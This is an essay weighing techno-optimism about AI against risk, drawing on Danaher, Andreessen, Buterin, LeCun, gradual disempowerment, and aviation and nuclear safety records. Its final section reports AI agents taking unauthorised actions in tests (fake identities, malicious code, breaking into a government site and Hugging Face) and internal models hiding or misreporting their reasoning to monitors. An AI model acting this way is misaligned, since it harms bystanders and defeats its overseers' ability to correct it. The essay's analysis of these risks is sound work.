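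He accepts that cells grow at their own speed, that clinical trials take time and that some of the necessary data doesn't exist. The larger gap in his argument is that he describes a world in which "everything goes right" without trying to show that it is probable. Most people would agree that such a world would be good, but his argument also depends on its being likely. By late 2026 AI matched only part of his description. It could prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, but was still unreliable at everyday research work.

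### Why technology is not enough

Danaher accepts that technology alone cannot make the good prevail. People have to invent and build it, and they can use much of it to do harm. The nuclear bomb was a great technical achievement, but few people would say it brought in an era of hope.

A society that wants a good future therefore needs ways to generate ideas, select the good ones and turn them into working things. Selection is the hardest of the three. Markets favour ideas that make a profit, and democracies favour ideas that most voters like. Scientists keep ideas that survive testing and convince their colleagues, while regulators allow ideas that comply with the rules. None of these methods selects ideas for the good they will do, so harmful ones can succeed, as leaded petrol did in the market for half a century.

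AI could make selection harder by producing more ideas to check. Suppose inventors come up with 100 ideas a year, ten of which are harmful. Inspectors check them all and catch nine of the ten. If AI increases the number of ideas to 1,000, of which 100 are harmful, and the inspectors only have time to check 200, chosen at random, they will see about 20 of the harmful ideas and catch about 18. About 82 will get through, compared with one before.

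The number of good ideas also rises, from 90 to 900, so society might still be better off, unless one of the 82 is a way to cause a plague. AI could also help the inspectors, and then the result depends on whether checking speeds up as much as inventing.

### Optimism without evidence

The criticism Danaher takes most seriously is that optimists have no good evidence about the future. Nobody can check a claim about the technology of 2060 the way they can check Pinker's figures. Danaher cites Michael Keary, who criticised climate models for assuming that technology would improve smoothly, when past inventions have come in bursts and sometimes by luck. The philosopher Alexander Wilson goes further and compares techno-optimism to a superstition. He argues that people who stay optimistic without evidence must be assuming that the future will somehow reward their attitude.

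Danaher grants that predictions more than a few years ahead are dubious, but replies that pessimists have the same problem. That is a fair answer to anyone who is certain of doom, but it does not answer a follower of Hans Jonas, who would give priority to the forecast of doom because nobody knows which forecast is right.

He also suggests a conservative answer, that if the good prevails today, people may be able to keep it that way by preventing society from changing too much. This answer works badly for AI, because Amodei and Andreessen both expect it to transform society. The more society changes, the less we can infer about the result from the success of present arrangements.

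### Modest optimism and the self-fulfilling step

Danaher concludes that strong techno-optimism about the future is indefensible, but he defends a modest version that depends on human effort:

1. It is reasonable to believe that technology could help to make the good prevail.
2. Whether it does depends to a meaningful extent on what people do together, including the institutions they build.
3. Believing that they can succeed makes people more likely to do what success requires.
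4. So people should adopt this belief and act on it.

The third step makes optimism partly self-fulfilling. Danaher bases it on the work of the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti and on several psychological studies. Shelley Taylor and her colleagues studied patients with HIV and breast cancer, and Sandra Murray and her colleagues studied people who idealised their romantic partners. In both groups, people with more positive beliefs tended to do better. One possible reason is that hopeful patients feel less stress and take better care of themselves.

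These studies leave room for doubt even about individuals. Patients who are less ill have more reason to be hopeful, and people with kind partners find it easier to idealise them. And when Penelope Schofield and her colleagues followed 179 Australians with lung cancer, the optimists lived no longer than the others.

The findings are also difficult to apply to whole societies. A patient can decide to take her tablets, but one citizen has almost no control over how AI develops. A citizen who is confident that humanity will handle it well may reasonably leave the work to other people. Danaher recognises that the belief has to be about what people can do collectively, but the studies he cites are about individuals.

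Two campaigns by the World Health Organization show how confidence can help or harm a collective effort. In 1967 it stepped up its campaign against smallpox, and the last natural case occurred ten years later. Governments would probably not have paid for the campaign if they had thought eradication was impossible. The organisation had been just as hopeful about eradicating malaria. In Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, spraying with DDT helped reduce malaria from millions of cases a year to 17 in 1963. The authorities thought they had nearly eliminated the disease and stopped most of the spraying. By 1969 there were more than 500,000 cases a year.

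Bortolotti and Danaher both warn against this kind of complacency. Their optimist believes success is possible if people work for it, not that it will come anyway. Suppose AI has a 70 per cent chance of turning out well if people work hard to make it safe, and a 30 per cent chance if they do not. Someone who thinks either disaster or success is certain has no reason to do that work. The useful belief is that the work improves the odds, and a frightened person can believe this as firmly as a cheerful one.

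Even with all that work, AI in this example would still have a 30 per cent chance of turning out badly, so someone could accept every step of Danaher's argument and still be very afraid. He adopts the belief partly because it does good. That makes the optimism prudent, in the sense that a fear can be prudent, but it is not evidence that the danger is small.

### Andreessen and the market

In his June 2023 essay for a16z, "Why AI Will Save the World", Andreessen considers five fears about AI. He rejects four of them: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society with harmful content, take all the jobs and cause crippling inequality. He accepts the fifth, that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things. He proposes enforcing existing laws and using AI for defence. For example, people could use cryptographic signatures to prove that a video is genuine. Enforcing laws is a better answer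 to bank fraud than to an engineered plague, because prosecuting those responsible would not reverse the deaths.

One optimistic argument about jobs is that machines make goods cheaper, so customers can spend more on other things, and new industries then hire the displaced workers. This assumes that the new industries will need people. If AI can do the new jobs more cheaply too, employers may have little reason to hire anyone.

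In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) uses comparative advantage to argue that people will still have work as technology improves. Even someone who is best at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others, because her time is limited. That is a good reason to expect some work for people, but it does not guarantee that the work will pay enough to live on.

The manifesto comes close to Danaher's strong form of optimism. Andreessen writes that more technology can solve any material problem, and that markets and invention form a "techno-capital machine" that spirals upwards for ever. He denies being a utopian, though, and relies on markets as well as technology. He uses them to select ideas, and likes them partly because they work even when people are not well-intentioned.

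He argues that everyone benefits, citing the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that inventors keep only about 2 per cent of the value their technology creates. But this figure only describes how the gains are divided, so it does not show that markets will reject a product that is profitable for its maker and dangerous to everyone else.

Andreessen also writes that slowing AI down will lead to preventable deaths, and that allowing them is "a form of murder". The first claim could be true. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI could eventually prevent one death in ten, a year's delay would lead to roughly 6 million deaths. However, in a world of 8.2 billion people, lowering the chance of extinction by 0.07 percentage points would save about as many lives on average. A year's delay that lowered the risk by more than this would save lives overall, even without counting future generations.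 Andreessen can ignore this possibility only because he denies that there is any such risk.

Andreessen ends by quoting the physicist David Deutsch, who says that people have a duty to be optimistic because the future is open and they are responsible for it. This sounds much more like Danaher's modest optimism and is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's image of a machine that spirals upwards for ever. If the future is open, it could also go badly, and the duty includes studying how it could. Yet Andreessen lists "existential risk" and "risk management" among the names of what he considers a campaign against technology.

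Karpf, in *A reply to Noah Smith tech optimism*, calls Andreessen's optimism a political project to protect investors and entrepreneurs from democratic accountability. Andreessen does invest in AI companies, but his motives don't show that his arguments are wrong. He is in a weak position to complain about suspicion of his motives, since in his June essay he tells readers to distrust AI safety researchers because they are paid to worry.

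### Buterin and defensive technology

Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published his essay a month after the manifesto. He agrees with much of it. He points to a chart of life expectancy over the past century in which both world wars appear as dips but the overall rise is far larger. He thinks the benefits of technology are so great that even a decade's delay can do great harm.

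Buterin disagrees about what produced the benefits. Newer technology often fixes problems that older technology caused, but he argues that this doesn't happen automatically. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it. Solar panels became cheap after people spent decades worrying about the climate and paying for research. In both cases people chose a direction they would not have taken for profit alone.

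This pattern holds only if someone survives the problem to fix it. Buterin makes an exception for AI partly because he thinks a superintelligent AI that turned against people might leave no survivors. He regards AI as a new type of mind that could overtake humanity.

Vitalik Buterin proposes "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers. His examples include air filters and faster vaccines against pandemics, and secure chips that protect a phone even if somebody hacks the rest of it. He also likes Community Notes, a system on the social network X that adds corrections to posts when users from across the political spectrum approve of them. The *d* also stands for decentralisation and democracy, because he distrusts plans that give a small group great power and rely on that group to be wise.

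Buterin accepts that it can be hard to tell which technologies are defensive. An AI system that finds flaws in software, for example, helps both the company that repairs them and the criminal who exploits them. He also admits that air filters and secure phones don't solve the problem of superintelligence. He fears that even a friendly superintelligence could end up keeping people as pets. His tentative answer, which is much more speculative than his case for vaccines, is for people to merge with AI, starting with devices that connect computers directly to the brain.

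Buterin is more hopeful than Danaher about how good the future could be, but both think that technology will make the good prevail only if people choose carefully which technologies to build.

### Amodei's hopes and warnings

Amodei wrote in 2024 that he focuses on the risks because they are the only thing standing between humanity and a fundamentally positive future. In a companion essay about those risks, *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses appearing in about 2027. The country might have hostile aims of its own, terrorists might use it, or a dictator could use it to seize power. Even if it were peaceful, it could cause mass unemployment or change the world so fast that society became unstable.

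He writes that it is "deeply unclear" whether our social and political systems are mature enough to handle this power. Yet Axios reported that he remained optimistic that people would get through the transition. He believes the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully, and he calls the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling. This reverses Danaher's third step, since people who think they are bound to fail may not try.

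Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, also thinks hope should begin with fear. In *Import AI 431*, Clark (2025) compares AI to a creature in a dark room that people would prefer to think was a pile of clothes on a chair. He says those who refuse to believe in the creature are guaranteed to lose, while those who master their fear may find a way to tame it and live with it.

Amodei's claim that the odds are good depends on people acting decisively, which they may not do. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 90 per cent if governments and companies act decisively and 50 per cent if they don't. If there is an even chance that they will act, the overall chance of a good outcome is 70 per cent. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that they will act, it falls to 54 per cent. Two people could agree with everything Amodei writes about AI and still have reason to differ greatly in how much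 they fear it, because they disagree about whether governments and companies will act.

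## Whether optimism rests on trust in people and institutions

Yann LeCun, who does not expect AI to end in disaster, told the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 that people are fundamentally good. He said that many "doomers", who do expect disaster, don't believe this, and either distrust people or don't trust institutions to make them behave properly. If he is right that this explains the disagreement, much of the argument about AI is about human beings, and testing AI models won't settle it.

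His explanation fits the Americans who told pollsters in September 2026 that they worried more about people misusing AI than about AI acting alone, but not Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone even if its makers are kind and careful. It also fits Bengio poorly, because he proposes licences, compulsory insurance and treaties, which someone who had given up on institutions would be unlikely to propose.

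### Good intentions, competence and good rules

LeCun believes that people mean well, that they know what they are doing, and that institutions produce good results even when people fall short. The first belief does not imply the second. A father may be sure that a babysitter means well and still not want her to drive his children home. LeCun blames humanity's mistakes on a lack of intelligence or knowledge, and he expects AI to supply what is missing. That is a good reason for hope if people are well-meaning but ignorant. But fraudsters also fail for lack of knowledge, and AI could help them succeed.

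Trust in institutions doesn't require a high opinion of people. The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), endorsed the maxim that anyone designing a government should suppose every man a knave who cares only for his own interest. He admitted it was strange that a maxim could be true in politics but false in fact, and explained it by saying that people behave worse in groups. Fear of disgrace restrains someone acting alone, but a party member can count on his own side's approval and soon learns to ignore everyone else's complaints. Likewise, an engineer who would never deceive a friend may keep quiet about a fault when the whole team wants to release the product.

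James Madison, in *Federalist 51* (1788), defended the proposed American constitution on similar grounds. He wanted each branch to have the means and a personal motive to resist the others, so that rival interests would make up for the lack of better motives. He still considered dependence on the voters the main control on government and these arrangements an extra precaution.

A follower of Madison could therefore think badly of AI companies and still be an optimist, if she expected competitors, courts and inspectors to keep them in check. Someone else could admire everyone who works at those companies but be frightened because he thinks nobody could stop them if they made a mistake. If LeCun replies that this person distrusts institutions, he is only restating the fear that nobody will be able to control AI.

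### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the person or institution being trusted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, trusting someone means relying on them to be both competent and willing to do something, and accepting the risk that they will let you down. Trust is justified if the evidence supports it and well-grounded if the other person is trustworthy. It can be either one without the other, just as fear can be warranted or fitting without being both. For example, a saver who carefully checks a bank's accounts, not knowing that they are forged, has justified trust in an untrustworthy bank.

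People also usually trust a person or institution to do a particular task. A patient may trust a government agency to test medicines but doubt that it could inspect an AI model. An investor may trust an AI company to write good software but not to delay a profitable release. LeCun's question in the interview, "Do you trust institutions?", is therefore hard to answer without knowing which institution and which task he means.

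Watching someone closely is a sign of limited trust, and the constitutions that Hume and Madison admired reflect distrust in this sense. But inspection does not remove the need for trust. If an inspector examines an AI company's safety tests, the public can worry less about whether the company is honest, but it has to rely on the inspector.

Trusting people can sometimes make them more trustworthy. Parents may lend a teenager the car, hoping he will become more responsible. Distrust can also be self-fulfilling, as in the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank, which Jedlička (2026) retells in *Why do we need social singularity?*. If customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they will all withdraw their money and it will fail. Public confidence can therefore help to keep a bank or a currency stable, but it cannot make the sandbox around an AI system more secure.

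### How good people can produce a disaster

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Destruction here means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball, but thinks nobody has good grounds to be confident that it doesn't. Several of his examples do not require anyone to act maliciously.

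One is an honest error. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, American scientists expected a new hydrogen bomb to explode with a force of 6 megatons, or 8 at most. The force was 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that only one of the two types of lithium in the bomb would react. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. During the Second World War, physicists had calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and correctly concluded that it could not. Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that the mistake was in the lithium calculation and not in the earlier one.

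A race can be just as dangerous. Bostrom imagines that the wartime physicists had found a 1 per cent chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and needed ten more years to rule it out. They would have wanted to wait, but would have feared that Hitler would go ahead.

Suppose two AI companies must each decide whether to spend six months testing a new model. If both test, the result is worth 3 to each, and if both skip the tests, it is worth 1 to each. If only one tests, it gets nothing and the other gets 4. Each company does better by skipping the tests whatever the other does, so both end up with 1, although both would prefer 3. Good intentions may not help, because each company may think it is the more careful one and so believe that the world will be safer if it wins. They need an agreement that each can count on the other to keep, or a regulator who makes both test.

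Bostrom's third kind of case does involve bad people, but only a few. He asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. Most people would never use one, but in any large population a few would, out of hatred, delusion or curiosity.

The number of people able to cause a catastrophe matters more than how good people are on average. Suppose one person in a million would release a deadly plague if they could. If only 10,000 specialists know how, the chance that any of them would do it is about 1 per cent. If AI teaches 100 million people how, about 100 of them would, even though people are no worse on average.

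Bostrom argues that a civilisation would need constant surveillance of everyone and effective government at the world level to protect itself against every invention of this kind. He presents this as an option to consider, not a plan. It would require much more trust in institutions than LeCun asks for, since whoever controlled the surveillance could use it to set up a permanent tyranny. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. Bostrom thus takes the danger more seriously than Hanson does, and is also the one prepared to consider giving institutions more power.

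### Good people's AI against bad people's AI

LeCun argues that malicious users will not have better technology than good people, so "my good AI" will face "your bad AI". He expects everyone to have an AI assistant that screens their messages, much as a spam filter does now. A foreign government's propaganda system would then have to get past an assistant at least as clever as itself. He also expects AI systems to stop any that goes out of control. He thinks breakthroughs spread too quickly for anyone to stay far ahead, and says other researchers reproduced AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, within three months.

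Defences have kept up with attacks in some areas. LeCun told TIME in 2023 that Facebook's software had gone from automatically detecting about 25 per cent of hate speech to detecting 95 per cent in about four years. These numbers resemble a measure that Facebook publishes, the share of removed posts that its software found before a user complained. That measure leaves out posts nobody noticed, so its rise shows that the software improved, but it doesn't measure how much hate speech remained.

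Defenders can also tolerate missing some spam and hate speech. A filter that stops 99.9 per cent of a million fraudulent emails still lets through 1,000, but most recipients will ignore them. If a defence stopped plague releases at the same rate, 1,000 attempts would carry a 63 per cent chance of at least one getting through.

Defenders also have to use their technology in time. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. Two months later a program called WannaCry used the flaw to lock more than 200,000 computers whose owners had not installed the fix, including some in British hospitals. Releasing the fix was not enough, because the attackers needed only to find computers that nobody had updated.

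Sometimes there is no good defence. Eighty years after Hiroshima, no country can reliably intercept a large nuclear attack, so governments rely on the threat of retaliation. That threat deters a state that wants to survive, but not a lone attacker who doesn't care about surviving. LeCun rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons because he expects AI to develop gradually. Gradual progress makes it less likely that one country will suddenly gain a decisive lead, but it doesn't make a plague easier to stop once someone has released it.

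LeCun's answer is therefore strong for scams and propaganda, where attacks are frequent and most of the damage is reversible, but weaker for rare attacks that could kill millions. For it to work, the AI police must also be reliable.

### The dispute over open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run and alter the models. LeCun wants developers to do this because his greatest fear is that a few companies will control what everyone reads and hears. He argues that if people are to get most of their information through AI assistants, democracy needs assistants that reflect many languages, cultures and political opinions, and that a handful of companies will not provide them.

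His critics worry about what a few users would do. In 2023, TIME asked him about a Stanford researcher's comparison of releasing open models to leaving a grenade where anyone in a grocery shop could pick it up. He replied that open models had been available for several years without leading to massive disinformation, cyberattacks or new pathogens. That was reasonable evidence about the models of the time, but none of them could break into a well-protected company network by itself. Two of OpenAI's closed models have since done so in the UK AI Security Institute's test, after the institute switched off their safeguards. A user who has a model's weights can often remove its safeguards too, by training the model a little further.

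People on every side of this dispute trust some institutions and distrust others.

| Whom someone trusts most | Policy this supports | The danger if the trust is misplaced |
|---|---|---|
| The public and open debate | Publish the weights | A few users do great harm, and nobody can recall the model |
| Regulators | Require licences and inspections before release | Officials miss dangers, or protect established companies from competition |
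| AI companies | Let companies keep the weights and sell access | A few companies gain enormous power |

Knowing that someone trusts institutions tells us little about which AI policy they will support. LeCun and a supporter of strict licensing could both truthfully say that they trust institutions, but LeCun would mean democracy, free speech and researchers who share their work, while the licensing supporter would mean inspectors. Even a complete ban would require trust in the governments that enforced it.

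One argument for caution is that a company that keeps a model's weights secret can still publish them later, but it cannot take them back once it has published them. LeCun could reply that companies may become too powerful to challenge while everyone waits. Bostrom considers a compromise for biology, in which a few closely monitored firms would make DNA to order and the public could not buy DNA synthesis machines. Applied to AI, this would be the closed system LeCun objects to, with outside monitoring added. Another compromise would be to publish a model only after defenders have had time to prepare for what it can do. That would keep some of the benefits of openness, but it would work only for dangers that defenders can prepare for.

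### Whether institutions will still need people

In 1629 Charles I dismissed the English Parliament and ruled without it for eleven years. He recalled it in 1640 because he needed money to fight the Scots. A century later, Hume observed that the House of Commons could use its control over money to take all the king's other powers. He thought the Commons held back because the king could give away so many posts that enough members had an interest in keeping him strong. In both cases, rulers and representatives restrained themselves because they needed something from each other.

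Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could remove this kind of need everywhere. Their reasoning can be set out as follows:

1. Companies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation.
2. AI may come to do most of that work better and more cheaply.
3. Competition will push companies and governments to hand their work and decisions to AI.
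4. As institutions stop needing people, they will have less reason to serve them. People who have lost economic power will also find it harder to defend their political power.
5. So humanity could permanently lose control of its future, even if no AI system ever rebels.

On this view, making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent the outcome, and nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing it. The argument is awkward for LeCun's diagnosis because someone can share his confidence in institutions and still accept it. Institutions may work well now, but on this view they do so partly for a reason that may disappear.

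Some countries already depend less on their citizens' work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a future government funded by taxes on AI with oil states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and says that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia, which is fairly rich and spends heavily on its citizens. But Saudis cannot elect their national government, so the comparison works better as a warning about political power than about poverty. Norway also has a lot of oil but has remained a democracy, probably because it was a stable one before it found the oil. This supports the paper's advice to tax AI early, while governments still need their citizens.

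The most detailed reply is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes published online. It accepts that wages may disappear but argues that people will still own companies and machines, so the income from AI will go to people. If AI systems earned money of their own, governments could tax it. Presidents and company heads would also have strong selfish reasons to keep control, and honest AI advisers would warn them if they were losing it. The author guesses that all of humanity losing power to well-behaved AI is about ten times less likely than either a few people seizing extreme power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong aims.

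This is a good objection to the claim that *everyone* would lose power. But it leaves open the possibility that economic power could become very concentrated, and most people own little beyond a home or a pension. A family with no wages and no shares would take little comfort from humans still running the world.

One proposal in the same notes is to give every citizen an AI system to represent their political interests. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* answers that states and corporations are also agents with their own goals. In its hypothetical example, individuals now have 60 per cent of the world's influence, and corporations and states have 20 per cent each. If AI doubled the influence of individuals but multiplied that of corporations and states by ten, the individuals' share would fall to about 23 per cent, even though each individual had become more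 powerful.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) replies that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. The right to vote matters, but an election result takes effect only if officials, police officers and soldiers act on it. People do those jobs today, and they can refuse to serve a government that ignores the result. If AI did them instead, whether the result took effect would depend on whoever controlled the AI.

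Jedlička objects that the argument leaves out resistance. He says Kulveit and his colleagues include feedback that makes matters worse but none that corrects them, so they describe a society that slides towards disaster almost without opposition. Real societies notice what is happening to them and fight over it. He expects the anticipation of very powerful AI to cause upheaval before such AI exists. The local votes against data centres in 2026 fit his view. If he is right, public fear could help keep institutions answerable to people.

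But strikes can succeed because employers need workers, and boycotts because companies need customers' money. If AI removes those needs, people will have less leverage when they want it most. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest for the next few years, while AI still depends on human workers, local planning permission and voters.

### Trust and fear in surveys

If LeCun is right, people who distrust other people or institutions should fear AI more. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) tested something close to this with an American survey. It found that trust in government, trust in AI companies and trust in AI itself are related but distinct. Along with perceived risk, trust was a moderate to strong predictor of whether people wanted to slow AI down or ban some kinds of it. People who trusted AI companies were less likely to want restrictions, as LeCun would expect,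 but people who trusted the government were more likely to want them.

People's existing attitudes seem to matter more than information. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a study in which telling citizens about ethical AI had little effect on their trust. Privacy concerns and existing trust in government or AI were better predictors.

Distrust of human institutions can also make AI more attractive. *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* cites research in which people who trusted the medical system trusted a human doctor more than an AI, while people who distrusted the system did not. It also reports that people in very corrupt countries tend to be more willing to let AI make decisions. Someone who expects a clerk to ask for a bribe may reasonably prefer a machine. This finding shows that distrust of people need not turn into distrust of AI,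 though someone willing to let a machine issue permits may still fear what much stronger AI might do.

Trust in AI varies widely between countries. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) reports a survey, conducted with the accounting firm KPMG, of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, over half of whom were unwilling to trust AI. The public relations firm Edelman found in 2025 that 72 per cent of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32 per cent in the United States. Chinese respondents also report much more trust in their government than Americans do, which fits LeCun's claim, although some may hesitate to criticise the government to a pollster. South Korea fits the claim less well, because its people were the least worried about AI in Pew's 25-country survey, yet only about 37 per cent had much trust in their national government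 in a 2023 survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

People may be willing to use AI systems they only half trust, which *Beyond the machine* calls a "trust paradox". They may find the systems useful, or have an employer who expects them to use one.

In 2026, many Americans distrusted both companies and politicians to manage AI. In the September poll reported by CBS News, people tended to think that AI companies would not manage AI responsibly by themselves. They wanted companies and the government to share the responsibility, and more wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it. The October AP-NORC poll found that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, AP reported. Yet about four in ten trusted neither party to handle AI, and 67 per cent disapproved of President Trump's handling of it.

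These answers are consistent, because a person can want the law to restrain AI companies and still think little of the politicians who would write it. Hume thought about government in roughly this way. But people who hold both views have little reason for optimism, since they want the companies restrained and do not know anyone they would trust to do it. Ron Theusch, the truck driver who worries about driverless trucks, told AP that he had no way to control what AI becomes.

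The surveys can't show that distrust causes the fear. Fear of AI may make people angry with a government that does nothing about it, or something else, such as a precarious job, may cause both. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. Democrats may be more worried because they distrust a Republican president, or because they were already more willing to regulate business. Surveying the same people before and after a change of government would help distinguish these explanations.

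The surveys also cover the general public, whereas LeCun was talking about people who expect catastrophe, many of whom study AI for a living. Even if distrust explains someone's fear, the fear may still be correct. A man who stays off a new bridge because the builder's last two collapsed is acting out of distrust, and he has good evidence for it.

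## How far institutions have earned confidence over AI

Institutions' records with earlier technologies can justify trusting them with AI only if AI is similar to those technologies. Governments and companies made flying very safe, but they acted decades late on asbestos and leaded petrol. Whether they deserve trust with AI depends on why they did better with flying, and on whether they had the same advantages with AI in 2026.

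### How flying became safe

Yann LeCun chose a strong example when he compared AI to the jet engine. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and a colleague estimated that a passenger boarding a commercial flight between 1968 and 1977 had about a 1 in 350,000 chance of dying. Between 2018 and 2022 the chance was about 1 in 13.7 million, nearly 40 times lower. Flying became safer partly because investigators learned from the thousands of deaths that TIME's editors mentioned.

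The first jet airliner, the British Comet, entered service in 1952. In January 1954 one broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline immediately stopped flying Comets, and engineers changed every part they thought might be responsible. Flights resumed in March, before anyone knew the cause. About two weeks later another Comet broke up near Naples and killed 21 people. Investigators then put a whole fuselage in a tank of water and pressurised it again and again until it burst. They found that repeated flights had weakened the cabin's metal. Comets did not return to airline service until 1958.

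The first stop was voluntary and quick, but it ended too soon. The problem was resolved only after someone outside the airline found the cause.

Flying also became safer because governments made rules. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and killed 128 people, and two years later Congress created the agency that now regulates American aviation. A new airliner cannot carry passengers until its maker has shown that it is safe and received a certificate. The separate National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and can criticise the regulator as well as the airline. LeCun's comparison leaves out this regulation. In June 2023 he rejected rules that would stall the development of AI, according to *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023). Aviation rules do stall every new airliner until it is certified.

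Even the aviation safety system fails when companies check themselves. American regulators let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety checking on the 737 MAX. One crashed in October 2018, the others kept flying, and a second crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

### The ozone treaty and nuclear arms control

Every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to cut production of CFCs. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and rich members paid poorer ones to switch to other chemicals. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, began supporting limits once it expected to sell the substitutes.

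Cheating on the CFC ban is hard to hide because scientists can measure the gases in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. The damage to the ozone layer was also slow and reversible, so governments had time to make up for starting late.

Nuclear arms control has a more doubtful record. Governments have cut the number of warheads from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. But in January 1961 an American bomber broke apart over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded in a memo that a single low-voltage switch had kept one from exploding, and the public did not see the memo until 2013. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the captain of a Soviet submarine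 reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at American ships until another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

Eighty years without a nuclear war is weaker evidence of good management than it seems. If the chance of such a war had been 1 per cent every year, the world would still have had about a 45 per cent chance of avoiding one for 80 years. At that risk, a nuclear war in the next 80 years would be more likely than not. Airlines, by contrast, make more than 30 million flights a year, so luck explains very little of their safety record.

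The treaties can also lapse. New START, the last one that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

| Condition | Aviation | Ozone layer | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are visible | Yes | Yes, in measurements of the air | Often not, since governments kept near misses secret |
| Society survives the failures | Yes | Yes, if governments act within decades | Yes for accidents so far, but perhaps not for a large war |
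| There is time to learn | Decades | Decades | Decades, but minutes in a crisis |
| Someone is liable | Airlines and manufacturers | Countries that break the rules risk losing trade | Hardly anyone |
| Investigators are independent | Yes | Yes | Only under some treaties |

Institutions did best where all five conditions held. Several were missing for nuclear weapons, and the world has avoided disaster there partly because individual officers used good judgement and one switch worked.

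### Whether AI meets these conditions

Outside testers have uncovered some of AI agents' failures. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions while testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The models tried to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Most of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5.

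A break-in by an AI agent leaves no damage the public can see, and the company that runs the agent may be the first to know. In June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website for health statistics. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that the company took "way too long" to tell his government, as Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports. In November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet ruled on that claim.

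Amy Orben, who described the cycle of panics about technology, and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University want public registries where people can report harms from digital technology, much as drivers report faults in cars. They also suggest that governments should need less evidence before testing a safeguard if a company has obstructed independent research, the University of Cambridge reports. This would remove a company's incentive to withhold information from researchers.

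Unlike cracked metal, AI may also conceal its own faults. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites sources who said in November that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

Society has survived every AI accident so far, and the Hugging Face breach led OpenAI to change how it trains its models. LeCun expects engineers to learn from failures in this way. They can keep doing so only if an early accident with a much more powerful system is as limited as past ones.

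AI tests can also hurt bystanders, as when agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. LeCun rightly told TIME that nobody would build the first transatlantic jet and send it across the ocean untested with a thousand people aboard. But Hugging Face, unlike a test pilot who knows the risks and accepts them, had not agreed to any risk.

The Comet was out of airline service for more than four years after the second crash. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 allowed much less time to learn, lasting two weeks and eleven days. The comparison is a little unfair because software can be changed faster than an aircraft, but AI also changes faster between accidents.

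In September OpenAI proposed that developers should write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe, before continuing certain kinds of advanced training. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that a safety case for AI is hard to make as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

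**Liability.** California's lawsuit may show whether courts will hold AI companies responsible for what their agents do. Some laws, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI Act, already apply specifically to the most advanced models. In May, OpenAI (2026) explained how its safety practices fit these laws. The California act requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, but not to get permission before training or releasing a model.

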